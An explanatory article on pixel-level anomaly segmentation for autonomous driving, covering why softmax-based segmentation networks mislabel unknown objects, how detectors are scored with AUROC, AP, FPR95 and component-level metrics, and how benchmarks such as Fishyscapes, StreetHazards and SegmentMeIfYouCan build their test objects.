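# Pixel-level anomaly segmentation of unknown objects in driving scenes

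## What does it mean to find an unknown object pixel by pixel?

Anomaly segmentation is the computer vision task of marking, pixel by pixel, the objects in an image that fit none of the categories a vision system was trained to recognize. Most work on it concerns driving, where the unknown object might be a sheep or a fallen crate. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem that motivates this work with a picture of a tiger in a street scene. DeepLabv3+, then among the best networks for labelling such scenes, had been trained on street scenes without tigers, and it labelled the animal "person" with high confidence.

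### How a network labels a pixel

DeepLabv3+ performs semantic segmentation, giving every pixel one label from a fixed list. For road scenes, the list usually comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs from 50 cities, most of them German. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Omran and colleagues defined 30 classes and excluded the rarest from their benchmark, leaving 19. Eight of them cover people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven cover the surroundings: road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. These 19 are the known classes in most research on road anomalies. A network trained on Cityscapes learns to give the highest score at each pixel to the class the annotators chose.

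*WildDash*, a later driving benchmark by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, describes the task as assigning "a single best fitting label" to each pixel. One of the available labels will always fit best, even when the pixel belongs to an object that none of them describes, such as a tiger.

The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

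$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here *z* stands for a logit and *p* for a probability. The class with the highest probability becomes the label, and that highest probability is the softmax confidence. A toy network with three classes shows how this behaves:

| Pixel | Logits (person, car, road) | Exponentials | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 1 | 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% |
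| B | 6, 2, 1 | 403.4, 7.4, 2.7 | 97.6%, 1.8%, 0.7% |
| C | 1, −1, −2 | 2.72, 0.37, 0.14 | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% |

Between A and B, the "person" logit grows by two and the confidence rises from 84% to 98%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many confident mistakes to this fast growth of the exponential function. When they gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

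At pixel C, every logit is three lower than at pixel A, so the evidence for every class is weaker. The probabilities are still identical, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. An alternative score, MaxLogit, preserves that level.

This is why the network cannot output "none of these". The 19 probabilities must sum to one, so even an object that resembles none of the listed classes has all of its probability divided among them. The nearest thing to "none" would be an even spread, about 5% for each class. But every pixel that counts in ordinary training is labelled with one of the 19 classes, so nothing in training pushes the network towards an even spread on strange objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still starts from the observation that modern segmentation networks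 can assign only their predefined labels.

### Why not add a twentieth class?

Adding a class for everything else may not catch a new object, because the object need not resemble the examples used to train that class. In Cityscapes, those examples could come from regions labeled "void", which annotators used wherever a region was unclear or fitted no other class. Training normally skips these pixels. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) lists animals, luggage, chairs and movable bins under void, along with mountains, street lights, the backs of traffic signs and areas too distant or too hidden to identify. A network that learns void as a class therefore learns this particular mixture.

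Blum and colleagues retrained DeepLabv3+ with void as an extra output and used the void score to find anomalies. Compared with softmax confidence, this raised average precision (AP), where 100 is perfect, from 1.8 to 10.3 on real photographs and from 12.9 to 45.0 on street scenes with pasted-in objects. But the retraining also lowered the mean intersection over union (mIoU) on the known classes, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, from 80.3% to 70.4%.

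*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) compared the same two approaches on two newer sets of real photographs. The void class had a higher AP on general street anomalies (36.8 against 28.0) but a lower one on obstacles lying in the road (9.2 against 15.7).

A "background" class did even worse. *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) used the probability of this class as an anomaly score and measured AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. The background class reached 58.6% on the simulated StreetHazards scenes. On real photographs in which motorcycles and trains played the unknown objects, it reached only 31.2%, which means it usually ranked normal pixels as more anomalous. Plain softmax confidence scored 87.7% on the simulated scenes and 84.2% on the photographs. Hendrycks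 and colleagues suggest that a background class may not correspond to rare visual features.

### From strange images to strange pixels

Researchers first studied how to detect unknown inputs using whole images. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a classifier's softmax confidence. They argued that a confidence of 80% means little on its own, but unfamiliar images tend to get lower confidence than familiar ones, so ranking images by confidence can still separate the two groups. They tested this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, by mixing in pictures from SUN, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. Although average confidence on the SUN pictures was a fairly high 72%, the AUROC was 95%, and it was 97% when random noise replaced the scenes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper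 with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and the practice of reusing existing datasets as tests.

Others repeated the test with new pairs of datasets. Chan and colleagues list CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, among the common pairs. These tests are relatively easy because each image comes entirely from one dataset or the other, and the datasets differ in subject, framing and style.

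WildDash brought the idea to driving. Zendel and colleagues included 15 "negative" images among its 156 test images, meaning images that a sound system should recognise it cannot handle. They included an aquarium, a close-up of an anthill, an indoor group photo, sensor noise and a street scene turned upside down. The scoring accepted either a legitimate label or a mark of "invalid", because an upside-down street still contains a road. Their own network's confidence was noticeably lower on the altered and out-of-scope images, and they proposed suppressing its labels when confidence dropped in this way.

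A car is far more likely to encounter an ordinary street with one unknown object in it than a view filled entirely by something unknown, such as an anthill. A single judgment about the whole image is little use on such a street, because the driver, human or automated, needs to know where the object is. Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) made an early move to scoring each pixel in *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, but they still tested on WildDash, then the only public test set with out-of-distribution images. Fishyscapes and StreetHazards followed in 2019, both with unknown objects inside otherwise normal scenes.

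### What changes at pixel level

In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) define a detector as a function that gives every pixel in an image an anomaly score. A higher score means the pixel is more likely to belong to an unknown object. Applying a threshold to these scores produces a mask of flagged pixels. Softmax confidence can serve as the anomaly score once its sign is reversed, and the network already computes it for every pixel.

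Other image-level methods are harder to apply to individual pixels. One family takes a network's internal features for a new image and searches for their nearest neighbours among features stored from training. An image classifier needs one such search per image, but Blum and colleagues found that a segmentation network would need more than 10,000 per layer, so they had to restrict the search to a single layer.

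Working pixel by pixel also requires far more decisions. A Cityscapes image measures 2048 by 1024 pixels, or about 2.1 million. A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of them flags some 21,000 pixels, enough to fill a square 145 pixels wide. These decisions are not independent. Bevandić and colleagues note that most networks compute their labels on a grid at least four times coarser than the image, so each grid cell covers at least 16 pixels and mistakes occur in patches. Known and unknown things also sit side by side, and the network judges each pixel using a wide area around it, so the familiar road around a crate affects the crate's scores.

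Borders between known classes cause the most trouble for softmax confidence. Where a car meets the road behind it, the probability passes smoothly from one class to the other, and somewhere in between the two are about equally likely. Confidence drops there just as it does on an unknown object. Bevandić and colleagues also attribute uncertainty to distant or dark parts of the scene and to pairs of classes that people confuse, such as fence and wall. They distinguish this uncertainty, which comes from the data and its labels, from uncertainty about things that were absent from training. Only the second kind signals an anomaly, but both lower softmax confidence.

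A rough comparison across datasets suggests that pixels that are ambiguous but harmless can outnumber anomalous ones several times over. Cordts and colleagues had 30 images labelled twice, by different annotators. The two versions agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after leaving out those that either annotator had labelled void, so careful people disagree on about 2% of clearly labelled pixels. By Chan and colleagues' count, anomalies cover 0.23% of the pixels in the validation images that Fishyscapes took from real road scenes.

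In one StreetHazards scene with a sheep, softmax confidence picked out only part of the animal and raised many false alarms elsewhere. Across that dataset, it wrongly flagged 33.7% of normal pixels at the threshold that caught 95% of anomalous ones (FPR95). Hendrycks and colleagues point to object edges as a visible source of the false alarms, but they also mention that an earlier attempt to remove the edge detections barely improved the scores, so edges cannot be the whole explanation.

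### What counts as unknown?

Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. A car in a novel colour does not qualify, because it is still a car. A road obstacle is any object on the drivable road, whether its class is known or not. A sheep on the verge is therefore an anomaly but not an obstacle. To show the difference, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, use the example of a tree that has fallen across the road, which is an obstacle but belongs to a known class, vegetation. They also warn that "anomaly" changes meaning between fields. In work on traffic video, it often refers to odd behaviour, such as an illegal manoeuvre. Shoeb and colleagues use "anomaly" only for rare cases of known kinds and call unknown categories "out-of-distribution".

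Domain shift is a change in place, weather, camera or road surface that alters how known classes look. Zendel and colleagues trained a network on Cityscapes whose mIoU fell from 63.8% on that dataset to 16.5% on WildDash's validation images, which come from all over the world. Cordts and colleagues deliberately recorded none of Cityscapes in heavy rain or snow, so a snow-covered road looks new to a network trained on it, even though "road" is one of its classes. A detector that reacts to anything new will flag the snowy road along with the crate. Chan and colleagues saw something similar when methods that model the statistics of Cityscapes images did poorly on unfamiliar road surfaces.

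Even with these definitions, the boundary of "unknown" remains unclear. Chan and colleagues give cars, vans and rickshaws as an example. The Cityscapes class "car" includes vans with a continuous body, but Bevandić and colleagues observe that small transport vehicles are labelled "car" in some places and "truck" in others. Cityscapes has no class for rickshaws. WildDash labels an auto rickshaw as a motorcycle, or as a truck if it is used mainly for transport. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) later introduced separate "van" and "pickup" labels. Whether a rickshaw counts as an anomaly therefore depends on the class definitions, which no detector can recover from the image alone.

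Chan and colleagues respond by marking ambiguous regions as void and excluding them from the scoring. They also add a second test, for road obstacles, that ignores class, since it hardly matters to a driver whether the object in the lane is a strange car or a new kind of vehicle.

### What a vehicle could do with the map

The most modest use is to reject unreliable labels, as *Fool Me Once* (2021) does with the network's class predictions wherever it detects unfamiliar content. A system can also replace the labels. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for 3D point clouds, relabels every point whose anomaly score exceeds a fixed threshold as an "outlier" and leaves the other points' classes unchanged. The car's planning software would then receive the tiger as an unknown object rather than a pedestrian.

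Hendrycks and colleagues mention that such a flag could trigger a cautious fallback policy or hand the decision to a human. A map can also be useful after the drive. In *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink (2020) cut out the suspicious regions and searched for similar ones. This could help engineers notice that their training data lacks a whole category of object.

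## How are detectors scored when the unknown object fills a fraction of a percent of the image?

A map of anomaly scores raises no alarms until someone chooses a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the use. Researchers therefore mostly compare detectors with measures that either cover all thresholds or fix a required level of detection. These measures build on three quantities:

- Recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags.
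- The false positive rate is the share of normal pixels that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous.

As anomalies become rarer, precision can fall sharply even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates this with two sets of 20 items. In both, a classifier catches 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. Its precision is 60% when half the items are positive, but 33% when only a quarter are.

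### AUROC, AP and FPR95

Lowering the threshold flags more pixels, so recall and the false positive rate both rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and AUROC is the area under it. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%, so lower is better.

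Take an image of 1024 by 2048 pixels, of which 0.12% are anomalous, and a detector that reaches 95% recall at a false positive rate of 5%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous pixels | 2,391 | 126 | 2,517 |
| Normal pixels | 104,732 | 1,989,903 | 2,094,635 |

Only 2.2% of the flagged pixels are anomalous, or about 44 false positives for every true positive. Yet FPR95 is 5%, and AUROC is at least 90%. If the scores of normal and anomalous pixels follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC is 99% and AP is about 53%.

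McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive a pair of formulas that explain the gap:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right] \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

Here *t* is the score of a randomly chosen anomalous pixel, FPR(*t*) is the false positive rate at that score, π is the share of pixels that are anomalous, *F*(*t*) is the share of all pixels that score above *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over anomalous pixels. An anomalous pixel that scores exactly at the threshold in the example contributes a loss of 0.05 in the AUROC formula. The AP formula divides that 0.05 by 0.051, the share of pixels flagged, which gives a loss of about 0.98.

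The measures can rank two detectors in opposite orders. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the StreetHazards paper, compared softmax confidence with dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. On StreetHazards, dropout had the higher AP (7.5 against 6.6) but a much worse AUROC (69.9% against 87.7%) and an FPR95 of 79.4%, more than twice that of softmax confidence. Dropout may have ranked more true anomalies at the very top while leaving many others near the bottom.

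Blum and colleagues consider ROC-based measures unsuitable for such unbalanced data, so they rank detectors on Fishyscapes by AP and also report FPR95. Galesso, Bravo and colleagues prefer AP for the same reason in *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). The driving benchmark *AD4AD* (2026) still reports pixel-level AUROC as well as AP.

McDermott and colleagues argue that class imbalance alone does not make AP a better measure than AUROC. Suppose a normal pixel ranks just above an anomalous one, and an improved detector swaps them. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair sits in the ranking, but AP rises more if the pair is near the top. In their view, the choice of measure should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the measure should give more credit for corrections among low-scoring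 pixels.

A crate on a motorway may fill only a fraction of a percent of the image. Average precision (AP) is useful in such cases because it reflects how many alarms are real, which AUROC hides. But AP reveals little about how well a detector finds the last few percent of anomalous pixels. FPR95 helps fill that gap by measuring the false positive rate when the detector finds 95% of anomalous pixels.

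FPR95 has its own weakness, because it measures performance at only one threshold. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison of 16 methods on LostAndFound, a set of photographs of small road hazards, LR had the second-highest AP (83.7) but an FPR95 of 100%. To catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, it would have had to flag every normal pixel too. This can happen when slightly more than 5% of anomalous pixels share the lowest possible score. LR relies on a pretrained model that outlines objects only where it is prompted to, so the cause could be objects it never outlined.

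AP values from different datasets also have different baselines. Random scores give an AUROC of 50% on any dataset, but their AP equals the share of evaluated pixels that are anomalous. The pixel counts reported by Chan and colleagues imply a share of about 14% in their images of general street anomalies and 0.3% in their images of road obstacles. Relative to chance, softmax confidence therefore did better on the obstacles, where its AP was 15.7% (about 50 times chance), than on the general anomalies, where it was 28.0% (twice chance).

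### Counting objects instead of pixels

All three measures give a large object more weight than a small one. Suppose a scene contains one unknown object of 10,000 pixels and four of 100 pixels each. A detector that finds all of the large object and none of the small ones has a pixel recall of 96% (10,000 of 10,400), but an object recall of only 20% (one of five). The four misses would not affect FPR95, because it is measured at 95% pixel recall.

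For this reason, Chan and colleagues added component-level scores to SegmentMeIfYouCan. A single threshold first turns the anomaly scores into a mask. By default, this is the threshold with the best pixel-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on the labelled test images, although a vehicle would have no such labels. Flagged pixels that touch, even at a corner, form one predicted component, and the annotated anomalous pixels form true components in the same way.

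Each true component *k* then receives an adjusted intersection over union, or sIoU:

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

In this formula, *K̂*(*k*) is the union of the predicted components that overlap *k*, and *A*(*k*) is the set of pixels in the other true components. The numerator is the number of pixels of *k* that the detector found. The denominator is the number of pixels in either *k* or the overlapping predictions, excluding those in *A*(*k*).

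The adjustment matters when one predicted patch covers several objects. Suppose two crates of 100 pixels each stand close together, and a patch of 220 pixels covers both crates and the 20 pixels between them. Ordinary intersection over union would give each crate 100/220, or 45%. The adjusted version excludes the pixels on the other crate, so each gets 100/120, or 83%. Chan and colleagues chose this because, for driving, identifying which areas are anomalous matters more than counting the objects in them.

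A false alarm on empty road overlaps no true component, so sIoU alone would miss it. Each predicted component *k̂* therefore has its own score, the positive predictive value (PPV):

$$\text{PPV}(\hat{k}) = \frac{|\hat{k} \cap K(\hat{k})|}{|\hat{k}|}$$

*K*(*k̂*) is the union of the true components that the predicted patch *k̂* overlaps, so PPV is the share of that patch that lies on real anomalies.

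A cut-off τ converts both scores into counts. A true component is a true positive (TP) if its sIoU is above τ and a false negative (FN) otherwise. A predicted component is a false positive (FP) if its PPV is τ or lower. The counts combine into the component F1:

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

With τ at 0.5, for example, one method in the original comparison found 211 of 388 obstacles and produced 158 false components, for an F1 of 55.7%. The published score is the average over eleven values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. In the five-object scene, a detector with no false alarms would have an F1 of 33%.

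Component scores do not completely remove the effect of object size. If a prediction extends one pixel too far on every side of a 10-by-10 object, it covers 144 pixels and the sIoU is 69%. At τ = 0.70 and 0.75, the object counts as missed and the prediction as a false alarm. The same one-pixel error around a 100-by-100 object gives an sIoU of 96%.

Pixel and component scores can favour different methods. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle images, Shoeb and colleagues list RbA, which classifies whole regions, ahead of LR on pixel-level AP (95.1 against 92.0) but far behind it on component F1 (57.4 against 78.4). *AD4AD* uses a simpler alternative, per-region overlap, which averages the overlap with each true component, weighting all components equally.

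### Why scores from different papers may not be comparable

Hendrycks and colleagues computed each measure separately for each image and averaged the results, because the scores of all pixels together would not fit in memory. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of the whole test set before computing the measures.

Pooling pixels across images can lower a detector's scores even when it ranks the pixels within each image perfectly. Suppose normal pixels score 1 and a crate scores 3 in a daytime image, while normal pixels score 4 and a sheep of the same size scores 6 in an equally large night image. Every per-image measure is perfect, but after pooling, the crate ranks below every normal pixel in the night image. AUROC falls to 75%, AP falls to about 50%, and FPR95 rises from 0% to 50%. The pooled measures are the relevant ones for a car that uses the same threshold day and night. Per-image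 averaging also leaves out false alarms in images without anomalies, because recall is undefined there.

Some datasets are scored only on the road, while others also include buildings, trees and sky. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for one detector on LostAndFound. It had an AP of 87.5 and an FPR95 of 1.8% on the road region, but an AP of 0.2 and an FPR95 of 70.5% on the full frame.

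They attribute the collapse to false alarms away from the road, and a deployed camera does have to process those areas. But they treat LostAndFound as fully labelled, whereas Blum and colleagues found that it marked only the hazards and a coarse outline of the road. Detections of off-road objects that fit no Cityscapes class therefore also count as false alarms, so the full-frame result probably exaggerates the problem. Blum and colleagues added the missing labels to the LostAndFound images in Fishyscapes, with a void category for things outside the known classes. On 100 of those images, Chan and colleagues measured an AP of 5.6 for softmax confidence, compared with 30.1 on a larger selection of LostAndFound images scored only on the road.

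Marking pixels as void, which excludes them from scoring, changes precision even when the detector behaves identically. Suppose the 1024-by-2048 image keeps its 2,517 anomalous pixels, but only 39% of the frame counts as normal, as in the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle images. The same 95% recall and 5% false positive rate now give a precision of 5.5% instead of 2.2%. With 15% normal pixels, as in LostAndFound, precision is 13%. Chan and colleagues mark street lights and distant mountains as void in their general anomaly images, so a detector can flag every street light without lowering its score.

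By default, SegmentMeIfYouCan deletes predicted components under 500 pixels in its general anomaly images and under 50 pixels in its obstacle images before it computes component scores. For the maximized entropy method, this raised the component F1 on obstacles from 30.3 to 54.2. At τ = 0.5, false components fell from 758 to 158, while missed obstacles stayed at 177.

Chan and colleagues say they based the limits on the smallest true components, but they also report obstacles as small as 18 pixels. The filter would remove even a perfect outline of an obstacle that small. Shoeb and colleagues object that the filter discards the small detections for which segmentation is most useful and hides scattered false alarms. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a benchmark for laser scans in which 0.03% of points are anomalous, evaluates objects with as few as five points.

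Papers may report different values even for the same metric. Shoeb and colleagues list a component F1 of 48.5 for maximized entropy on the obstacle images, while the original benchmark paper lists 54.2. The AP, average sIoU and average PPV in the two papers agree, so the difference probably comes from how each averaged F1 over τ.

**Validation and test sets.** Fishyscapes has 100 public validation images from LostAndFound and 275 hidden test images, taken at different locations. It also has 30 public validation images and 1,000 hidden test images with pasted-in objects. Anyone can tune a detector on the public images, so a validation score is weaker evidence than a test score. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) reports its validation results separately in a supplement.

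A dataset's name does not always identify the images a paper used. Galesso and colleagues report results on a "Fishyscapes - LostAndFound" test split of 1,203 images, the same size as the original LostAndFound test set. SegmentMeIfYouCan has small validation sets, with 10 images of general anomalies and 30 of obstacles. Chan and colleagues warn that these sets do not represent the test data and advise against tuning on them.

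## Can simulated, pasted or withheld objects stand in for unknown ones?

Images with unknown objects, which are needed to test a detector, are hard to get. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) note in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* that such objects rarely appear in ordinary traffic, so a team has to choose them and place them by hand. Someone must then outline every object pixel by pixel. Truly dangerous situations can't be recorded at all.

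Both 2019 benchmarks therefore created many of their unknown objects artificially. For CAOS (Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation), Hendrycks and colleagues rendered 3D models in a driving simulator (StreetHazards) and withheld a few classes of a real dataset from training (BDD-Anomaly). For Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues pasted objects cut from photographs into real street scenes and added real images of road hazards as a check.

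A simulated or pasted object can be easier or harder to detect than a real one for reasons unrelated to its being unknown. If a pasted dog is brighter than the street around it, a detector can find it by brightness alone.

### Rendering 3D models in a simulated town

Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the Unreal game engine. After customizing both for several months, they could insert foreign 3D models into a town and re-render the whole scene, so that the same sun, cloud or rain affects the object and the street. They used 250 models. Three of CARLA's towns supplied 5,125 training images, a fourth supplied 1,031 validation images, and the fifth and sixth supplied 1,500 test images, which are the only ones that contain anomalies.

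A network for this benchmark learns 12 classes, including road, street lines, pedestrian, vehicle and a catch-all background class, instead of the 19 from Cityscapes. Training and test streets look equally artificial, so a detector cannot succeed just by telling rendered pixels from photographed ones. But the results apply only to a network whose street scenes all came from a game engine.

The choice of models is odd. Some could plausibly end up on a road, such as cows, dogs, sofas and refrigerators, but others are whales, dinosaurs, submarines, pirate ships, a lunar module, bassoons and grandfather clocks. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the objects may not be their natural size or appear where they naturally would. Bogdoll and colleagues add that most of them are in parts of the image that matter little for driving.

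A whale in a street counts as an anomaly under Chan and colleagues' definition, and the use of 250 object models makes it hard to tune a detector to a few kinds of object. It is less clear how well a detector's score on whales and pirate ships predicts its performance on crates and tyres. The boundary between anomalies and known classes is also unclear, because motorcycles, fire trucks and trailers count as anomalies although "vehicle" is one of the 12 known classes.

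CARLA-WildLife, a simulated dataset from 2022, avoids some of these problems. Bogdoll and colleagues report that it has 1,210 images with 18 types of object, such as dogs, bags and traffic pylons, all on the road ahead. They consider its objects more realistic because it uses a newer version of the Unreal Engine. However, its streets contain no other vehicles or people.

### Withholding a real class

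BDD-Anomaly uses real photographs and treats some familiar objects as unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues started from 8,000 labelled American driving images in the BDD100K dataset. They picked infrequent classes, moved every image containing one of them into the test set, and trained on the rest. The objects were in the street when photographed, so their lighting, shadows and edges are correct. Because the researchers moved whole images, the network never trains on these objects, even as unlabelled background.

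Two versions of the dataset exist under the same name:

| | First version (2019) | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld classes | motorcycle, train | motorcycle, train, bicycle |
| Training images | 6,688 | 6,280 |
| Validation images | 951 | 910 |
| Test images | 361 | 810 |
| Softmax confidence, AUROC | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Softmax confidence, AP | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Dropout, AUROC | 83.7% | 90.8% |
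| Dropout, AP | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Scores from the two versions are not comparable because the training images and unknown objects both differ. Softmax confidence improved on one measure and got worse on the other. Dropout was slightly behind softmax confidence on AUROC in the first version and three points ahead in the later one. The AUROC of the background class rose from 31.2% to 69.7%.

The withheld classes are also poor examples of unexpected objects. Motorcycles, trains and bicycles all belong to the 19 Cityscapes classes, and Bogdoll and colleagues object that anomalies created by withholding classes are usually not rare in the real world. A network trained on Cityscapes must be retrained before it can be tested, because it has already learned these classes. Chan and colleagues criticize the small number of classes and report several labelling mistakes.

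Withheld classes can resemble the ones that remain. A train looks much like a bus, so a network that has learned "bus" may confidently label a train as one. To avoid this, Vistas-NP, a 2020 set of 11,167 test images, withholds a whole category, everything to do with humans. That removes the lookalikes, but a real driving system is unlikely to be trained without people.

The two halves of CAOS do not always rank methods the same way. Dropout had a much worse AUROC than softmax confidence on StreetHazards but a better one on the later BDD-Anomaly. MaxLogit, which uses the largest raw class score, did best on both. Success on two very different kinds of stand-in is better evidence for a method than a high score on one.

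### Pasting objects into real streets

Blum and colleagues wanted a test that keeps changing because, they argue, a fixed set of objects may over time show only which methods suit those objects. They considered three ways to obtain new scenes several times a year: photographing them, rendering them, or blending photographs of new objects into scenes that already have labels. Labelling new street photographs was too expensive. Rendering gives consistent lighting and physically possible positions, but they chose blending because photographs of varied objects are much easier to find than textured 3D models.

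**Fishyscapes Static** pastes objects from Pascal VOC, a general collection of labelled photographs, into street scenes from the Cityscapes validation set. The objects come from 12 classes that Cityscapes lacks: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. A script chooses their size and position at random, placing mammals more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. Placement is otherwise unrestricted, so a sofa may float in front of a building, and an anomaly is about equally likely at every pixel that doesn't show the camera car.

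The Cityscapes images are public, so an entrant could cheat by comparing each test image with its original and marking whatever had changed. To prevent this, Blum and colleagues add artificial fog to the normal pixels of some images.

**Fishyscapes Web** uses objects from recently uploaded web images with transparent backgrounds. A script searches for the images with a changing list of keywords, and a person removes unsuitable ones, such as those with decorative borders. Entrants submit a program instead of a file of results, so Blum and colleagues can run it on objects that appeared online after the submission.

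**Fishyscapes Lost and Found** contains real photographs of small road hazards, taken with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues added the missing labels and removed sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes includes both.

The test images of all three sets stay hidden. If the anomalies were public, a team could train a classifier to separate those particular objects from Cityscapes, and its score would look just like that of a detector that recognizes unknown objects in general.

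### The dispute over visual giveaways

Hendrycks and colleagues object that cutting and pasting objects into scenes makes the task too easy. A pasted object has different lighting from the scene, an unnatural orientation, and edge effects around its outline. Software for detecting doctored photographs already finds such traces, so a model might score well by spotting edits. Hendrycks and colleagues present StreetHazards as the remedy.

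Blum and colleagues acknowledge the debate and respond partly with better blending. For the Web images of March 2019, they softened each pasted object's outline, moved its brightness towards that of the pixels it covered, adjusted its colours and added colour noise. From June 2019, they also used a new method to match the object's colours to the Cityscapes image, and added motion blur, a second blur that depends on the object's position in the image, and a glow that imitates overexposure.

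Since January 2020, some images have also contained pasted objects of known classes as a control, such as cars, people and buses cut out of Cityscapes training images. A detector that reacts to the pasting itself will flag these objects too, which counts as a false alarm and lowers its score.

The control is limited because the pasted cars come from the same camera as the background, and Blum and colleagues skip random placement and colour matching for them. A sheep from the web can therefore differ from the street in colour, sharpness and position in ways that a pasted car does not. The control can expose a detector that responds to the cut edge or the added blur, but not one that responds to an object from a different camera or in an impossible position.

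*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the creators of StreetHazards, repeated the complaint about lighting and orientation more than two years after the June 2019 changes. Chan and colleagues, who included Hermann Blum, the first author of the Fishyscapes paper, rejected both sides' synthetic images as unrealistic and unrepresentative of what can happen on real roads.

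### What the Fishyscapes scores reveal

The change of blending between March and June 2019 makes it possible to test the complaint. Blum and colleagues ran the same detectors on both Web sets, on Static and on Lost and Found, with these APs:

| Detector | Web, March | Web, June | Static | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Softmax confidence | 17.7 | 17.8 | 12.9 | 1.8 |
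| Bayesian DeepLab (dropout) | 52.1 | 54.7 | 48.7 | 9.8 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 27.7 | 43.6 | 31.3 | 34.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.4 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 3.5 |
| Embedding density, one layer | 61.2 | 30.4 | 40.9 | 3.0 |
| Embedding density, minimum over layers | 78.9 | 41.9 | 62.1 | 4.3 |

The last three rows list feature-based methods, which flag a pixel if its internal features were rare in training. These methods can respond to any unusual appearance, including an unusual edge or an unnaturally sharp texture.

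All three performed much worse when the blending changed. The AP of single-layer density fell from 61.2 to 30.4, and its FPR95 rose from 10.8% to 34.6%. The objects also changed, because the June set came from a new web search, but objects that were harder to recognize as unknown should have lowered the other detectors' scores too. The scores of softmax confidence and Bayesian DeepLab barely changed, and Dirichlet DeepLab improved by 16 points.

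Blum and colleagues conclude that the feature-based methods were detecting blending artifacts in the March images. They think the June blending fixed this, because later pasting in known objects had no effect on those methods. The first part of the complaint in the StreetHazards paper was therefore right about the March images for the feature-based methods. The conclusion that the June blending fixed the problem rests on the weaker control.

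The drop from Static to Lost and Found looks even worse, partly because anomalous pixels are rarer in Lost and Found, and rarity alone lowers AP. They make up only 0.3% of the evaluated pixels there, compared with about 2.5% in Static. The AP of the minimum-over-layers version of embedding density fell from 62.1 to 4.3.

If a detector separates anomalous from normal pixels equally well on both sets, its ratio of correct to false detections at any threshold shrinks by the same factor as the ratio of anomalous to normal pixels, which is about 8.5 here. A precision of 62.1% means 1.64 correct detections for each false one. Dividing by 8.5 leaves 0.19, or a precision of 16%. Because AP is an average of precisions, converting it this way gives a lower limit, so rarity alone should not reduce AP below 16.

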